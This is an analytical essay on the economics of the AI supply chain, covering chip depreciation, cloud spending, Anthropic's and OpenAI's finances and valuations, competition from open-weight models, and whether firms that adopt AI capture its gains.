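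Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports that Amazon said in July 2026 that its chip business had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue, and that it plans to make its Trainium chips more widely available late in 2027. Google now sells complete TPU systems, which contributed to its cloud growth. Amazon is also trying to reduce Nvidia's software advantage. Its TorchNeuron tool runs programs written in PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, on Trainium without rewriting, though this doesn't guarantee that they run fast.

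When an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from such chips, she largely avoided the question. Sales figures are also inconclusive. Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud companies grew by 71 per cent in a year, while revenue from smaller cloud providers, industry and other businesses grew by 195 per cent. The largest cloud companies may be replacing some Nvidia chips with their own, or the other customers may be growing from a lower base.

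For now, the supply of custom chips can't grow much faster than Nvidia's, because both depend on the same TSMC wafers and scarce memory. If custom chips do take sales from Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers will still get paid.

### How long a chip keeps its value

Cloud profits depend on an estimate of how long chips last. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, instead of subtracting the whole price from that year's profit. Accountants call this depreciation.

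Suppose a cloud provider spends $150 million on chips, rents them out for $100 million a year and has $40 million a year in other costs. If it spreads the cost of the chips over six years, depreciation is $25 million a year and operating profit is $35 million, a 35% margin, which is close to those of Amazon's and Google's clouds. If it spreads the cost over three years, depreciation is $50 million a year and operating profit is only $10 million, even though it has spent the same amount of cash.

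Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, thinks five or six years, the usual estimate of an AI chip's useful life, is too long. Nvidia answers such critics that developers can train models on the latest chips and use older ones to answer users' requests, then for other kinds of computing. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar replies that there are too few buyers for so many used chips, especially as Nvidia releases better ones roughly every year. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so a data centre with a limited power supply may earn more by replacing a working chip than by continuing to run it.

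He also pointed out that the hourly price of renting an H100 had fallen from over $8 to about $2.10 by December 2025, which he thought barely covered running costs. But by May 2026 the rent on a one-year H100 contract was 40 per cent above its low of October 2025, and in March Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, found that prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. Old chips therefore keep their value in a shortage. Kshirsagar's point about electricity still holds, and it will matter more once cloud providers can get as many new chips as they want.

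### Cheaper models and the DeepSeek episode

Hardware profits would also shrink if AI needed fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million in computing. Many investors concluded that if good models needed so little computing, developers would buy fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

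The shares recovered within months, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The number of chips the world needs is the number of tasks, times the computing each task takes, divided by the computing one chip can do. If better methods cut the computing per task to a tenth, demand for chips still rises as long as people run more than ten times as many tasks. This can easily happen, because cheaper answers make many new uses worthwhile.

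Demand for AI hardware rose in 2026 even as software and new chips made each token much cheaper to produce. The number of tokens that customers processed through Bedrock, Amazon's model marketplace, grew nearly 17-fold in a year, and rents rose even for old hardware. But more efficient models don't guarantee a hardware boom. H100 rents fell for much of 2025 as new chips arrived, and they could fall again if use grows more slowly than efficiency and supply combined.

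### Building on borrowed money

Continued growth also depends on whether buyers can keep paying. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Its quarterly interest bill rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had an outflow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter and issued $28.7 billion of debt. Its shares fell about 11 per cent in after-hours trading, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in further financing for AI through its 2030 financial year.

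These firms are not close to running out of money. Amazon's operations brought in $168 billion over the same twelve months, and it would have cash to spare if it built less. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over in its latest quarter, partly because some of the capacity it had planned to pay for arrived late. Hardware makers face the greater danger because a worried cloud provider can cut its orders much faster than a chip maker can find other customers. Zavier Wong, a market analyst quoted in The Straits Times, expects chip makers to "feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slow their spending.

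Nvidia would sell fewer chips but would still owe its suppliers for the $390 billion of parts and capacity it has promised to buy. It has also given guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion, mostly credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and its stakes in some of its customers could lose value. SK Hynix is better protected by its five-year contracts, provided that its customers can afford to honour them. It says it examines their finances before deciding how much capacity to build.

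### Firms that own several layers

Some companies are on both sides of these transactions. In the early 2000s, the large American technology firms that now lead in AI operated, on average, in two of the five layers Frost and colleagues distinguish, and they now operate in three or four. From 2020 to 2024, they took part in nearly 70 per cent of investment deals involving AI model developers.

Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. When a Gemini model answers a question in Google Search, no outside customer pays separately for the chip, the computing or the model. If Google's own chip makes the answer 5 cents cheaper than Nvidia's would have, an analyst could credit the 5 cents to chip design, cloud computing, the model or search. No one can tell from the accounts which is right. Google Cloud's reported profit also combines income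 from renting out computers, selling TPU systems and selling access to AI models.

A firm that owns several layers can have lower costs because it doesn't pay another company's profit margin at every step. It also gains power over competitors that need its inputs. For instance, a cloud provider that also trains models decides how much scarce computing to sell to rival developers and how much to keep. Frost and colleagues cite research suggesting that tighter control of such inputs may eventually keep new firms out and reduce innovation.

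Amazon relies more on other companies' models. Its Bedrock service offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers, so Amazon earns money whichever of them customers prefer. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so its profits change with the value of that stake. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud business's operating profit was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier, but the company's net income fell, mainly because the earlier quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic.

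## Whether model developers can keep the value they create

Cloud providers and hardware makers are counting on model developers to pay for much of what they build. Until October 2026, outsiders could judge the developers' finances only from leaks and funding announcements. Then Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Outsiders can now check some of the arguments about thin and fat margins against a developer's own accounts.

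### Anthropic's accounts

The table uses figures from the prospectus and its November update, as reported in The Indian Express (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The third-quarter computing cost comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

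| $ billion | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Computing, all purposes | 2.33 | 8.95 | about 10 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | nearly 60% |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Net loss | 13 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

The loss for the first half of 2026 includes Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit, $974 million between April and June.

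The huge net losses come mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may take shares instead of repayment. If those shares rise in value to $3 billion, accounting rules require the company to record a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's valuation rose so fast that such charges made up $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion half-year loss. The charge reflects a cost to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company, but it doesn't show whether selling AI models is profitable.

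Anthropic's cost of serving customers is more informative. It was only $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, because most of the company's computing went into training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents.

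Nishball and colleagues had estimated in May that Anthropic's margin on serving models had risen from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in a few months. SemiAnalysis, which published the estimate, sells research to investors and was spending on Anthropic's Claude models at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year, so it was not a disinterested observer or a typical customer. But the prospectus broadly confirms its figure. Competition had not pushed Anthropic's prices down to the cost of answering requests.

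Even so, Anthropic paid more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue to other firms for computing and partner fees. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies that run them can see Anthropic's commercial terms, and the prospectus warns that they could favour their own models.

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's revenue rose by about half to $10 billion in the third quarter, but its operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That loss is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $567 million, because it is based on an "adjusted" operating margin of −109 per cent. Anthropic's own adjusted margin for the quarter was about +15 per cent, so its adjustments must exclude roughly $3 billion of costs. The two companies also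 count revenue differently, as Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* points out. Even so, no plausible adjustment would close a gap this wide.

OpenAI has been running large losses for some time. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to audited figures obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

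OpenAI's sales then stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter largely blame the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can absorb such losses for a while. But it has also committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

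One leading developer therefore roughly covers its costs, while another loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. A general theory of what developers earn has to allow for that difference.

### How easily customers leave

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that model developers' profits will be thin by contrasting them with earlier software companies. A Facebook user can't easily leave because her friends are on Facebook, whereas a business that buys access to a model has no such tie.

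Frequent outages pushed some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors in April 2026, when the company was short of computing power, according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026). About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. Some large ones have promised to spend a minimum amount, but others can cut back at any time.

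Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, which means that for every $100 its customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, counting those who left. This is strong evidence of demand but weaker evidence of loyalty, because when nearly every business is using more AI, a customer can spend nine times as much with Anthropic and also start buying from OpenAI.

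Customers' purchases offer better signs of loyalty. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than half of the customers who generated at least $100,000 a year for Anthropic used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30 per cent in late 2025. A firm whose staff work in Anthropic's applications every day has to retrain them if it leaves. But a firm that buys Claude through a cloud marketplace can often buy a rival model through the same account.

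Nishball and colleagues think the ease of switching matters little if there is nothing as good to switch to. They point out that some customers pay six times the normal price for a faster version of Claude Opus, and that Anthropic announced its Mythos model at five times the price of Opus. SemiAnalysis was spending about 30 per cent as much on tokens as on its employees and said it would happily pay more. Few firms work like that, but SemiAnalysis is right that a buyer will pay for the better model if an error wastes hours of a specialist's time.

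This protects a developer only from inferior models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo stress that the leading models are close in capability, and OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business from Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, both companies have lowered some prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also concede that Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up despite almost unlimited resources, which helps the leading developers. With only two or three firms at the front, prices can stay above cost for longer than they could with ten.

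### Cheap open-weight models

The price ceiling described earlier depends on how much better the frontier model is than its nearest substitute. Nishball and colleagues say that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that costs $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, puts very little pressure on Claude Opus, which costs $5 and $25.

List prices exaggerate the difference, however. When SemiAnalysis uses Claude for coding, the model reads about 300 tokens for each one it writes, and it has already processed more than 90 per cent of what it reads. Anthropic stores that text and charges only $0.50 per million tokens to use it again. With exactly 90 per cent stored text, the average price per million tokens is

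(270 × $0.50 + 30 × $5 + 1 × $25) ÷ 301 = $1.03,

close to SemiAnalysis's own estimate of $0.99. At Kimi's list prices, with no discount for stored text, the same mix would cost 96 cents. A discount would make Kimi clearly cheaper again, but a customer who compares $4 with $25 is comparing the wrong numbers.

A small gap in quality can also be worth a lot on long tasks. Suppose a frontier model gets each step of a job right 95 per cent of the time, an open-weight model does so 90 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. On a job of 20 steps, the frontier model succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰) and the open-weight model only 12 per cent. This helps explain why the arrival of agents strengthened frontier developers' market position. If the models improve to 99.5 and 99 per cent per step, their success rates on the same job rise to 90 and 82 per cent, and many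 customers will settle for the cheaper open-weight model. The frontier developer then has to find longer or harder jobs on which its lead still matters.

People disagree about whether open-weight models are catching up. Someone who co-wrote a European AI proposal that Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite replied to their essay that Chinese open models appear to be falling further behind. This person pointed to a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, a US government testing centre, and suspected that developers' own scores had understated the gap. The Chinese developer MiniMax then released a model in early December to strong reviews, and its shares briefly rose by almost 50 per cent.

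Customers' choices are another way to measure the gap. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform that gives software companies access to many models. Open-weight models had reached 29 per cent of the volume there by Vercel's July 2026 report. Companies that use such a platform presumably find it easier than most to switch, so the share elsewhere could be lower. Even so, 29 per cent is too large to fit the claim that cheap models hardly matter. These models seem to have taken a good part of the ordinary work, while the frontier developers kept the work that pays best.

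Open weights can hold down prices only to a limited extent. Peterson notes that somebody still has to supply the computers and systems to run a free model, and that companies may stop giving their models away once they approach the frontier. A firm that has caught up would have more to gain from charging.

### Falling prices and rising margins

The price of a given level of capability has been falling quickly. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. In late November it released Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, two-thirds less. Anthropic says its September 2026 model Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost 25 per cent less than Fable 5 on typical work. In its August report, Vercel recorded a 13.6 per cent fall in cost per token.

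A developer's profit margin can rise even as its prices fall, provided its costs fall faster. Suppose it spends $9 to produce a million tokens and sells them for $15, a margin of 40 per cent. If it cuts the price to $5 while new chips and better software cut the cost to $1.50, its margin rises to 70 per cent. Nishball and colleagues think something like this happened with Opus. Anthropic's average price per token still rose, because most customers moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus.

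Rivals can get such savings too, because any competitor can buy the new chips and good software ideas spread. A developer keeps the extra margin until a rival with the same costs has both a comparable model and the capacity to serve more customers. The price should then fall again.

Lower prices also mean that usage has to grow very fast for revenue to grow. On Vercel's platform, the number of tokens from OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but their value at published prices rose by only about 15 per cent. Customers were paying roughly 40 per cent less per token, either because prices fell or because they chose cheaper models.

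### The next training run

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's most serious argument is that a developer earning a good margin on today's model must spend it on the next one or the others will catch up, so it can never stop and keep the profit. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Anthropic's accounts fit this so far. After serving its customers and paying for partners and marketing, the company had about $10.7 billion left in the first half of 2026. It spent all of that, and about $700 million more, on research, training and administration.

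But a firm growing this fast would reinvest heavily even if it had a secure monopoly. Reinvestment becomes a heavier burden only if costs rise faster than revenue. Epoch's trend is a 2.4-fold increase a year, or about 24 per cent a quarter, and Anthropic could easily keep pace with that, since its revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter. Its own research and development budget has risen faster, about fivefold in a year, or 50 per cent a quarter. Revenue growth easily covered that increase in the spring, when it was more than 140 per cent a quarter, but revenue growth of 47 per cent leaves no room for the margin to improve.

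The trap is more dangerous when rivals catch up with each model quickly. If a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month after serving costs, it has to stay competitive for six months to recover its training cost. If a rival matches it after three months, the developer is still $1.5 billion short and must already be paying for the next model.

OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stopped growing after GPT-6.2 disappointed users, which was enough to ruin its plan for the quarter. Yet annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion, and it would probably have fallen if customers had no attachment at all to their provider. Two months is too short to know how long such customers will wait for a better model, and a developer that stopped training altogether would need them to be much more patient.

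### Scarce computing power

Anthropic reports in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. This supports Nishball and colleagues' point that a shortage of computing power discourages price wars.

Developers haven't fully used the compute shortage to raise prices. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said developers prefer to limit how much each customer can use. This keeps more people on the service, though paying customers who hit a limit may still go elsewhere. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how developers have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, losing margin if they buy too much and customers if they buy too little.

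A shortage also makes computing more expensive for the developer. In the third quarter Anthropic bought an extra $5 billion of computing under short-term agreements, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and it named this as a primary cause of its operating loss. If the whole sum counted as an expense in that quarter, a price 12 per cent lower would have eliminated the loss. Part of what Anthropic could charge its customers because of the shortage therefore went to the owners of the computers.

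Long contracts protect Anthropic against such bills but create another risk. Its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion at the end of September, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over the coming years, largely regardless of how much it uses. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

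Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. It is in no immediate danger, but it made its commitments on the assumption that it would grow a great deal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a developer that bought capacity for tenfold annual growth but grew only fivefold would go bankrupt.

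These contracts weaken the scarcity argument as a forecast. If a glut of chips and memory led competitors to cut prices, Anthropic would have to match them while still paying for capacity it had reserved during the shortage.

### What investors are paying for

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Extra shares later brought the total to $93.5 billion, the largest public offering on record, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The price fell as low as $73.85 within a week but had reached a record $122.18 by 3 December. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts the company's market value at that price at about $1.63 trillion.

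The price rose by 65 per cent in eight days, during which Anthropic published no new accounts. Investors clearly don't know how much developers will keep of the value they create, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that developers will keep a lot. A more useful question is what would have to happen for investors to be right.

Peterson does this for the prices investors paid in early 2026, $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. The calculation starts from the valuation and works backwards to the revenue each company would need in ten years' time. In the main version, the value V of a company is

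V = Σ Rₜ × mₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)¹⁰]

where the sum runs over the years t = 1 to 10. Rₜ is revenue in year t, and mₜ is the cash margin, the share of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment, including the training of new models. The discount rate r is the annual return investors demand, and g is growth after year ten. The first part adds up the cash from the first ten years, and the second part gives the value today of everything afterwards.

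Peterson starts with annual revenue of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and assumes it grows at a constant rate for ten years, then at 2 per cent a year. The margin rises linearly from −10 per cent to its final level. With a discount rate of 15 per cent and a final margin of 25 per cent, OpenAI's revenue would need to grow by 49 per cent a year for a decade, reaching $1.32 trillion in year ten.

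In this calculation, three-quarters of OpenAI's valuation comes from cash earned after year ten. A 25 per cent margin on year-ten revenue of $1.32 trillion is $330 billion of cash, which grows by 2 per cent to $337 billion in year eleven. Dividing $337 billion by 13 per cent (the 15 per cent discount rate minus 2 per cent growth) gives about $2.6 trillion, the value in year ten of all later cash. Discounted at 15 per cent a year for ten years, that is worth about $640 billion today.

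The table shows how the required revenue changes with the two most important assumptions.

| Discount rate | Final cash margin | OpenAI, $ billion | Anthropic, $ billion | Combined, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 1,321 | 1,469 | 2,790 |
| 15% | 40% | 797 | 879 | 1,676 |
| 10% | 25% | 571 | 638 | 1,209 |
| 10% | 40% | 347 | 386 | 733 |

The highest total is almost four times the lowest because three effects multiply. A margin of 40 per cent instead of 25 makes each dollar of revenue worth 1.6 times as much. A discount rate of 10 per cent instead of 15 means dividing the cash after year ten by 8 per cent instead of 13, which makes it worth another 1.6 times as much. Discounting that value over ten years at the lower rate divides it by 2.6 instead of 4, which adds a further factor of about 1.6. Together these effects make a dollar of revenue after year ten about four times as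 valuable, and most of the total comes from those years.

The result hardly depends on how well the companies are doing now. Doubling both starting revenues lowers the main requirement by only 2 to 3 per cent, while halving the value of the cash after year ten raises it by about 63 per cent. So Anthropic's extraordinary sales growth in 2026 does little by itself to justify its price. Investors need the company to keep a wide margin for decades after paying for each new model. The two sides of the argument disagree about whether it can.

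Both margins are far above any that either company has sustained. Anthropic's operating result is near zero before taxes, and OpenAI's is deeply negative. Replacing the first five years of Peterson's path for OpenAI with the $278 billion cash deficit that the company reportedly projected for 2026 to 2030 raises OpenAI's required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

Peterson also compares the requirement with what customers might spend. If people and businesses worldwide spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI completes for them, the two companies together would need 56 per cent of it in the demanding case and 15 per cent in the easy one. Two leading firms could conceivably take 15 per cent, but 56 per cent would leave less than half for all other developers, the sellers of applications and the firms that install them. Income from royalties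 or stakes in other businesses could reduce how much the companies need to earn from selling models.

Prices have risen since. Peterson tests a higher case, with OpenAI valued at $1.43 trillion and Anthropic at $2 trillion, and finds a combined requirement of $5.37 trillion or $1.41 trillion. The two companies' combined valuation in early December was about the same as in that case. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's record share price implied a valuation of about $2.2 trillion, including shares that noteholders and employees can still claim.

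### Whether a lead can last

A developer would have a much better chance of keeping such margins if being ahead helped it stay ahead. This happened with Google in search. More searches gave it more data, which improved its results and attracted more searches, and Microsoft never caught up.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will happen widely in AI. The data that would improve a model for, say, a machine-tool maker sits on the maker's own servers, and business contracts usually forbid the developer to train on it. They also see a much smaller gap in scale between the leading developers and the makers of open-weight models than between Google and Microsoft, which had far fewer searches to learn from. They make an exception for coding, which makes sense because a developer can learn a lot from whether programs pass their tests, without using anyone's confidential data.

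AI-run research could produce a stronger version of the same effect. If a developer's best model helps build the next one, a small lead might grow by itself. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and OpenAI has made building an automated AI researcher a business goal.

Writing code is only part of research, though. If it took 40 per cent of the time on a project and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). The rest of the time goes on choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to run, and experiments need the same scarce computers that serve customers. AI can also help choose what to try, and more efficient experiments would need less computer time, so the speed-up could become much larger.

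Even if AI greatly speeds up research, the leading developer's lead doesn't necessarily grow. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival. If AI doubles the speed of research at both firms, the rival reaches the leader's present position in three months instead of six. The leader will have moved on by then, but each of its models has less time to earn back its cost. Suppose instead that the leader's better model doubles the speed of its research, while the rival's weaker model speeds up the rival's research by only half. In a year, the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes one and a half, so the lead widens by half a year's worth of progress, and the effect may compound.

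Which of these happens depends on whether rivals can get AI that is equally good at research. They can if the leader sells its best model to everyone, or if their own models are nearly as good. OpenAI's recovery with GPT-6 suggests that a follower could still catch up in 2026, when both companies were already using AI heavily in their own work. It is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research. Peterson adds that self-improving AI could enlarge the market and cut development costs, but that the effect on profits would still depend on competition.

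Rivals can also learn directly from the leader's model by training their own systems on its answers, a practice called distillation. They pay for every answer they collect, but Anthropic is trying to limit the practice. It estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It hasn't disclosed how much of that came from distillation, but shutting out such customers would mean giving up current revenue to protect its lead.

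## What adopting industries and their customers gain

Adopters gain only if AI is worth more to them than they pay developers for it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the surplus to go to adopters. They reason that anyone can buy access to a good model, but few organisations can rebuild their work around one.

### Why a good model is not enough

Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants to use AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can already do much of the analysis, such as reviewing old files and cross-checking declarations. But the authority has to legally justify every decision against a taxpayer, and the taxpayer can appeal.

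Suppose a tax authority's lawyers can prepare 5,000 cases a year and its present model flags 20,000 suspicious returns. A better model that flags 30,000 won't increase the number of cases, but a simpler procedure that lets the lawyers prepare 10,000 will double it. The better model could still help by ranking the returns more accurately, so that the 5,000 cases recover more money. It might also draft the legal justification, which would free some of the lawyers' time. So whether intelligence is the bottleneck depends on how much of the job a model can do, which changes with each generation. The need for an official with the legal power to sign the decision will probably last longer.

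Their other example is the digitising of American hospital records, on which the government spent $27 billion under the HITECH Act from 2009. More than a decade later, they write, physicians spent roughly half their day completing those records and about a quarter with patients. They conclude that hospitals had the technology but didn't know how to use it. The example is good evidence that buying technology doesn't reorganise a workplace, but weaker evidence that good organisers collect the returns, because it includes no hospital that benefited from reorganising. Doctors also had paperwork before 2009, so the figures don't show how much of this work the new systems added.

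Reorganising is hard partly because, as Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy*, managers have to change tasks, job boundaries, pay and reporting lines all at once and can't test each change separately first. A competitor that wants to copy the result faces the same difficulty. Developers may try to do some of this work for their customers, and would then get part of the return on it. This would fit the move into products and agents that *Up the Stack* predicts.

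### Which adopters keep the gain

A firm that reorganises well earns a rent only while its rivals can't do the same. Suppose firms A and B each make a similar product for $100 a unit, and 100 customers each buy one unit from one of them. Some customers would pay up to $20 more for A's product than for B's, others would pay up to $20 more for B's, and the rest lie evenly in between. AI cuts the cost of a unit by $10 for any firm that adopts it. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, the results are:

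| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | $120.00 | $120.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only A adopts | $113.33 | $116.67 | $1,361 | $694 |
| Both adopt | $110.00 | $110.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

While A is the only adopter, it earns an extra $361. Customers already gain something, because A lowers its price to win business from B, and B has to respond. Once B adopts too, customers get the whole $10, and both firms earn what they did before either adopted.

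If adopting AI costs each firm $300, A is still better off going first, because its $361 gain exceeds the cost. B is then better off following, because adopting recovers $306 of lost profit. Both firms end up with $700, less than they earned before AI existed. Widespread adoption is therefore poor evidence that adopters gain from AI.

Customers don't always get the full saving. A firm with no competitors has less reason to cut its price. If it loses customers at a steady rate as its price rises, it maximizes profit by cutting its price by only $5 when its cost per unit falls by $10. Skilled employees may also claim part of the gain as higher pay.

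An adopter can keep the gain only if it has something its competitors can't buy. That might be private data or expertise, but it can't be access to a frontier model, which competitors can buy too.

### Bridgewater's private judgments

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes how researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to replicate the judgment of the firm's investors on six routine tasks. Three required judging whether a document was relevant, for instance whether a central bank text signalled the direction of interest rates. The others involved finding where boilerplate began in a document or email, or separating it from new analysis.

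The researchers first bought labels from people who weren't investment experts, but many of the labels were wrong, so models trained on them did badly. Having experts check every document would have been expensive. Instead, the researchers trained a model on the cheap labels and tested it on the same documents. When the model disagreed with a label it had been trained on, either the document was difficult or the label was wrong, so they sent only those documents to the experts.

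With a bare description of each task, frontier models got about 50 per cent of the answers right. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised that to the mid-70s. The best frontier model reached 78.2 per cent, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Training raised Qwen from 44.8 to 84.7 per cent, above the 80 per cent the investors wanted before relying on a system. Running it also cost 13.8 times less per task.

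An answer counts as right here if Bridgewater's investors agree with it. The trained model learned from their labels, whereas the frontier models received only written instructions. The study suggests that examples can convey judgment that experts struggle to put into words. It doesn't show that Qwen is generally the better model, or that a frontier model trained on the same examples would do worse.

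Results from one firm on six narrow tasks also can't show how common such gains are. Bridgewater reports similar results on other internal tasks but hasn't published them. Thinking Machines has an interest in the result because it sells Tinker, the service the researchers used for the training. The study didn't measure whether sorting documents more accurately improves investment returns.

The cost comparison covers only running the model. If a firm would spend $138,000 a year on a frontier model, a custom one at Bridgewater's ratio would cost $10,000 to run. The custom model is worth building only if the experts' time, training and later updates cost less than $128,000 a year, or if the extra accuracy justifies spending more. A small firm with few documents might never recover the cost of building one.

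It is also uncertain how long such an advantage lasts. The law firm CMS (2026), discussing a Financial Times article, notes that newer general models have often overtaken models specialised in law or medicine, but that models adapted to a single firm may keep their advantage longer. In Bridgewater's tests, GPT-5.4 cost 43 per cent more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, which the study does not cover. Thomson Reuters, which owns a great deal of legal data, argues that many institutions can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models.

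Even a lasting advantage for Bridgewater might do little for the public. A fund that reads the news better than others profits largely at the expense of the investors on the other side of its trades. If every fund read the news equally well, most of the advantage would disappear.

### When cheaper computing lowers adopters' profits

Many firms pay an AI developer to fine-tune an existing model, which means adapting it to the firm's own data, on the developer's computers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* presents a mathematical model in which cheaper computing sometimes leaves these firms worse off.

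The model has one developer and two competing firms, which could be two sellers of AI legal assistants. Preparing the data is costly. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours of lawyers', engineers' and other experts' time on 30,000 legal questions for its own assistant. The developer first sets two fees, one for fine-tuning and one for each use of the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data to use and, after seeing the other's product, sets its price. The number of customers that firm 1 attracts is

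d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

where p is a product's price and q its quality, which rises by one unit with each unit of data. The two θs measure how readily customers switch to the cheaper or the better product. The profits are:

- Firm's profit = (price − usage fee) × customers − fine-tuning fee × data − cost of preparing data
- Developer's profit = usage fees + fine-tuning fees − computing cost of fine-tuning

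Preparing data and computing both become more expensive as the amount grows, so that twice the data costs four times as much.

When computing gets cheaper, the developer always gains. Its costs fall, and it lowers the fine-tuning fee, so the firms use more data and improve their products. This attracts more customers, whose questions bring the developer more usage fees. Consumers always gain too, because they get better products. The firms' profits, however, fall if computing is still expensive and rise only once it is fairly cheap.

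The table shows the effect for one set of invented values. Both θs and the cost coefficient for data preparation are 1, and the quality of the model before fine-tuning is 0. The first column gives the cost coefficient for computing, and the other columns are indexed so that the first row equals 100.

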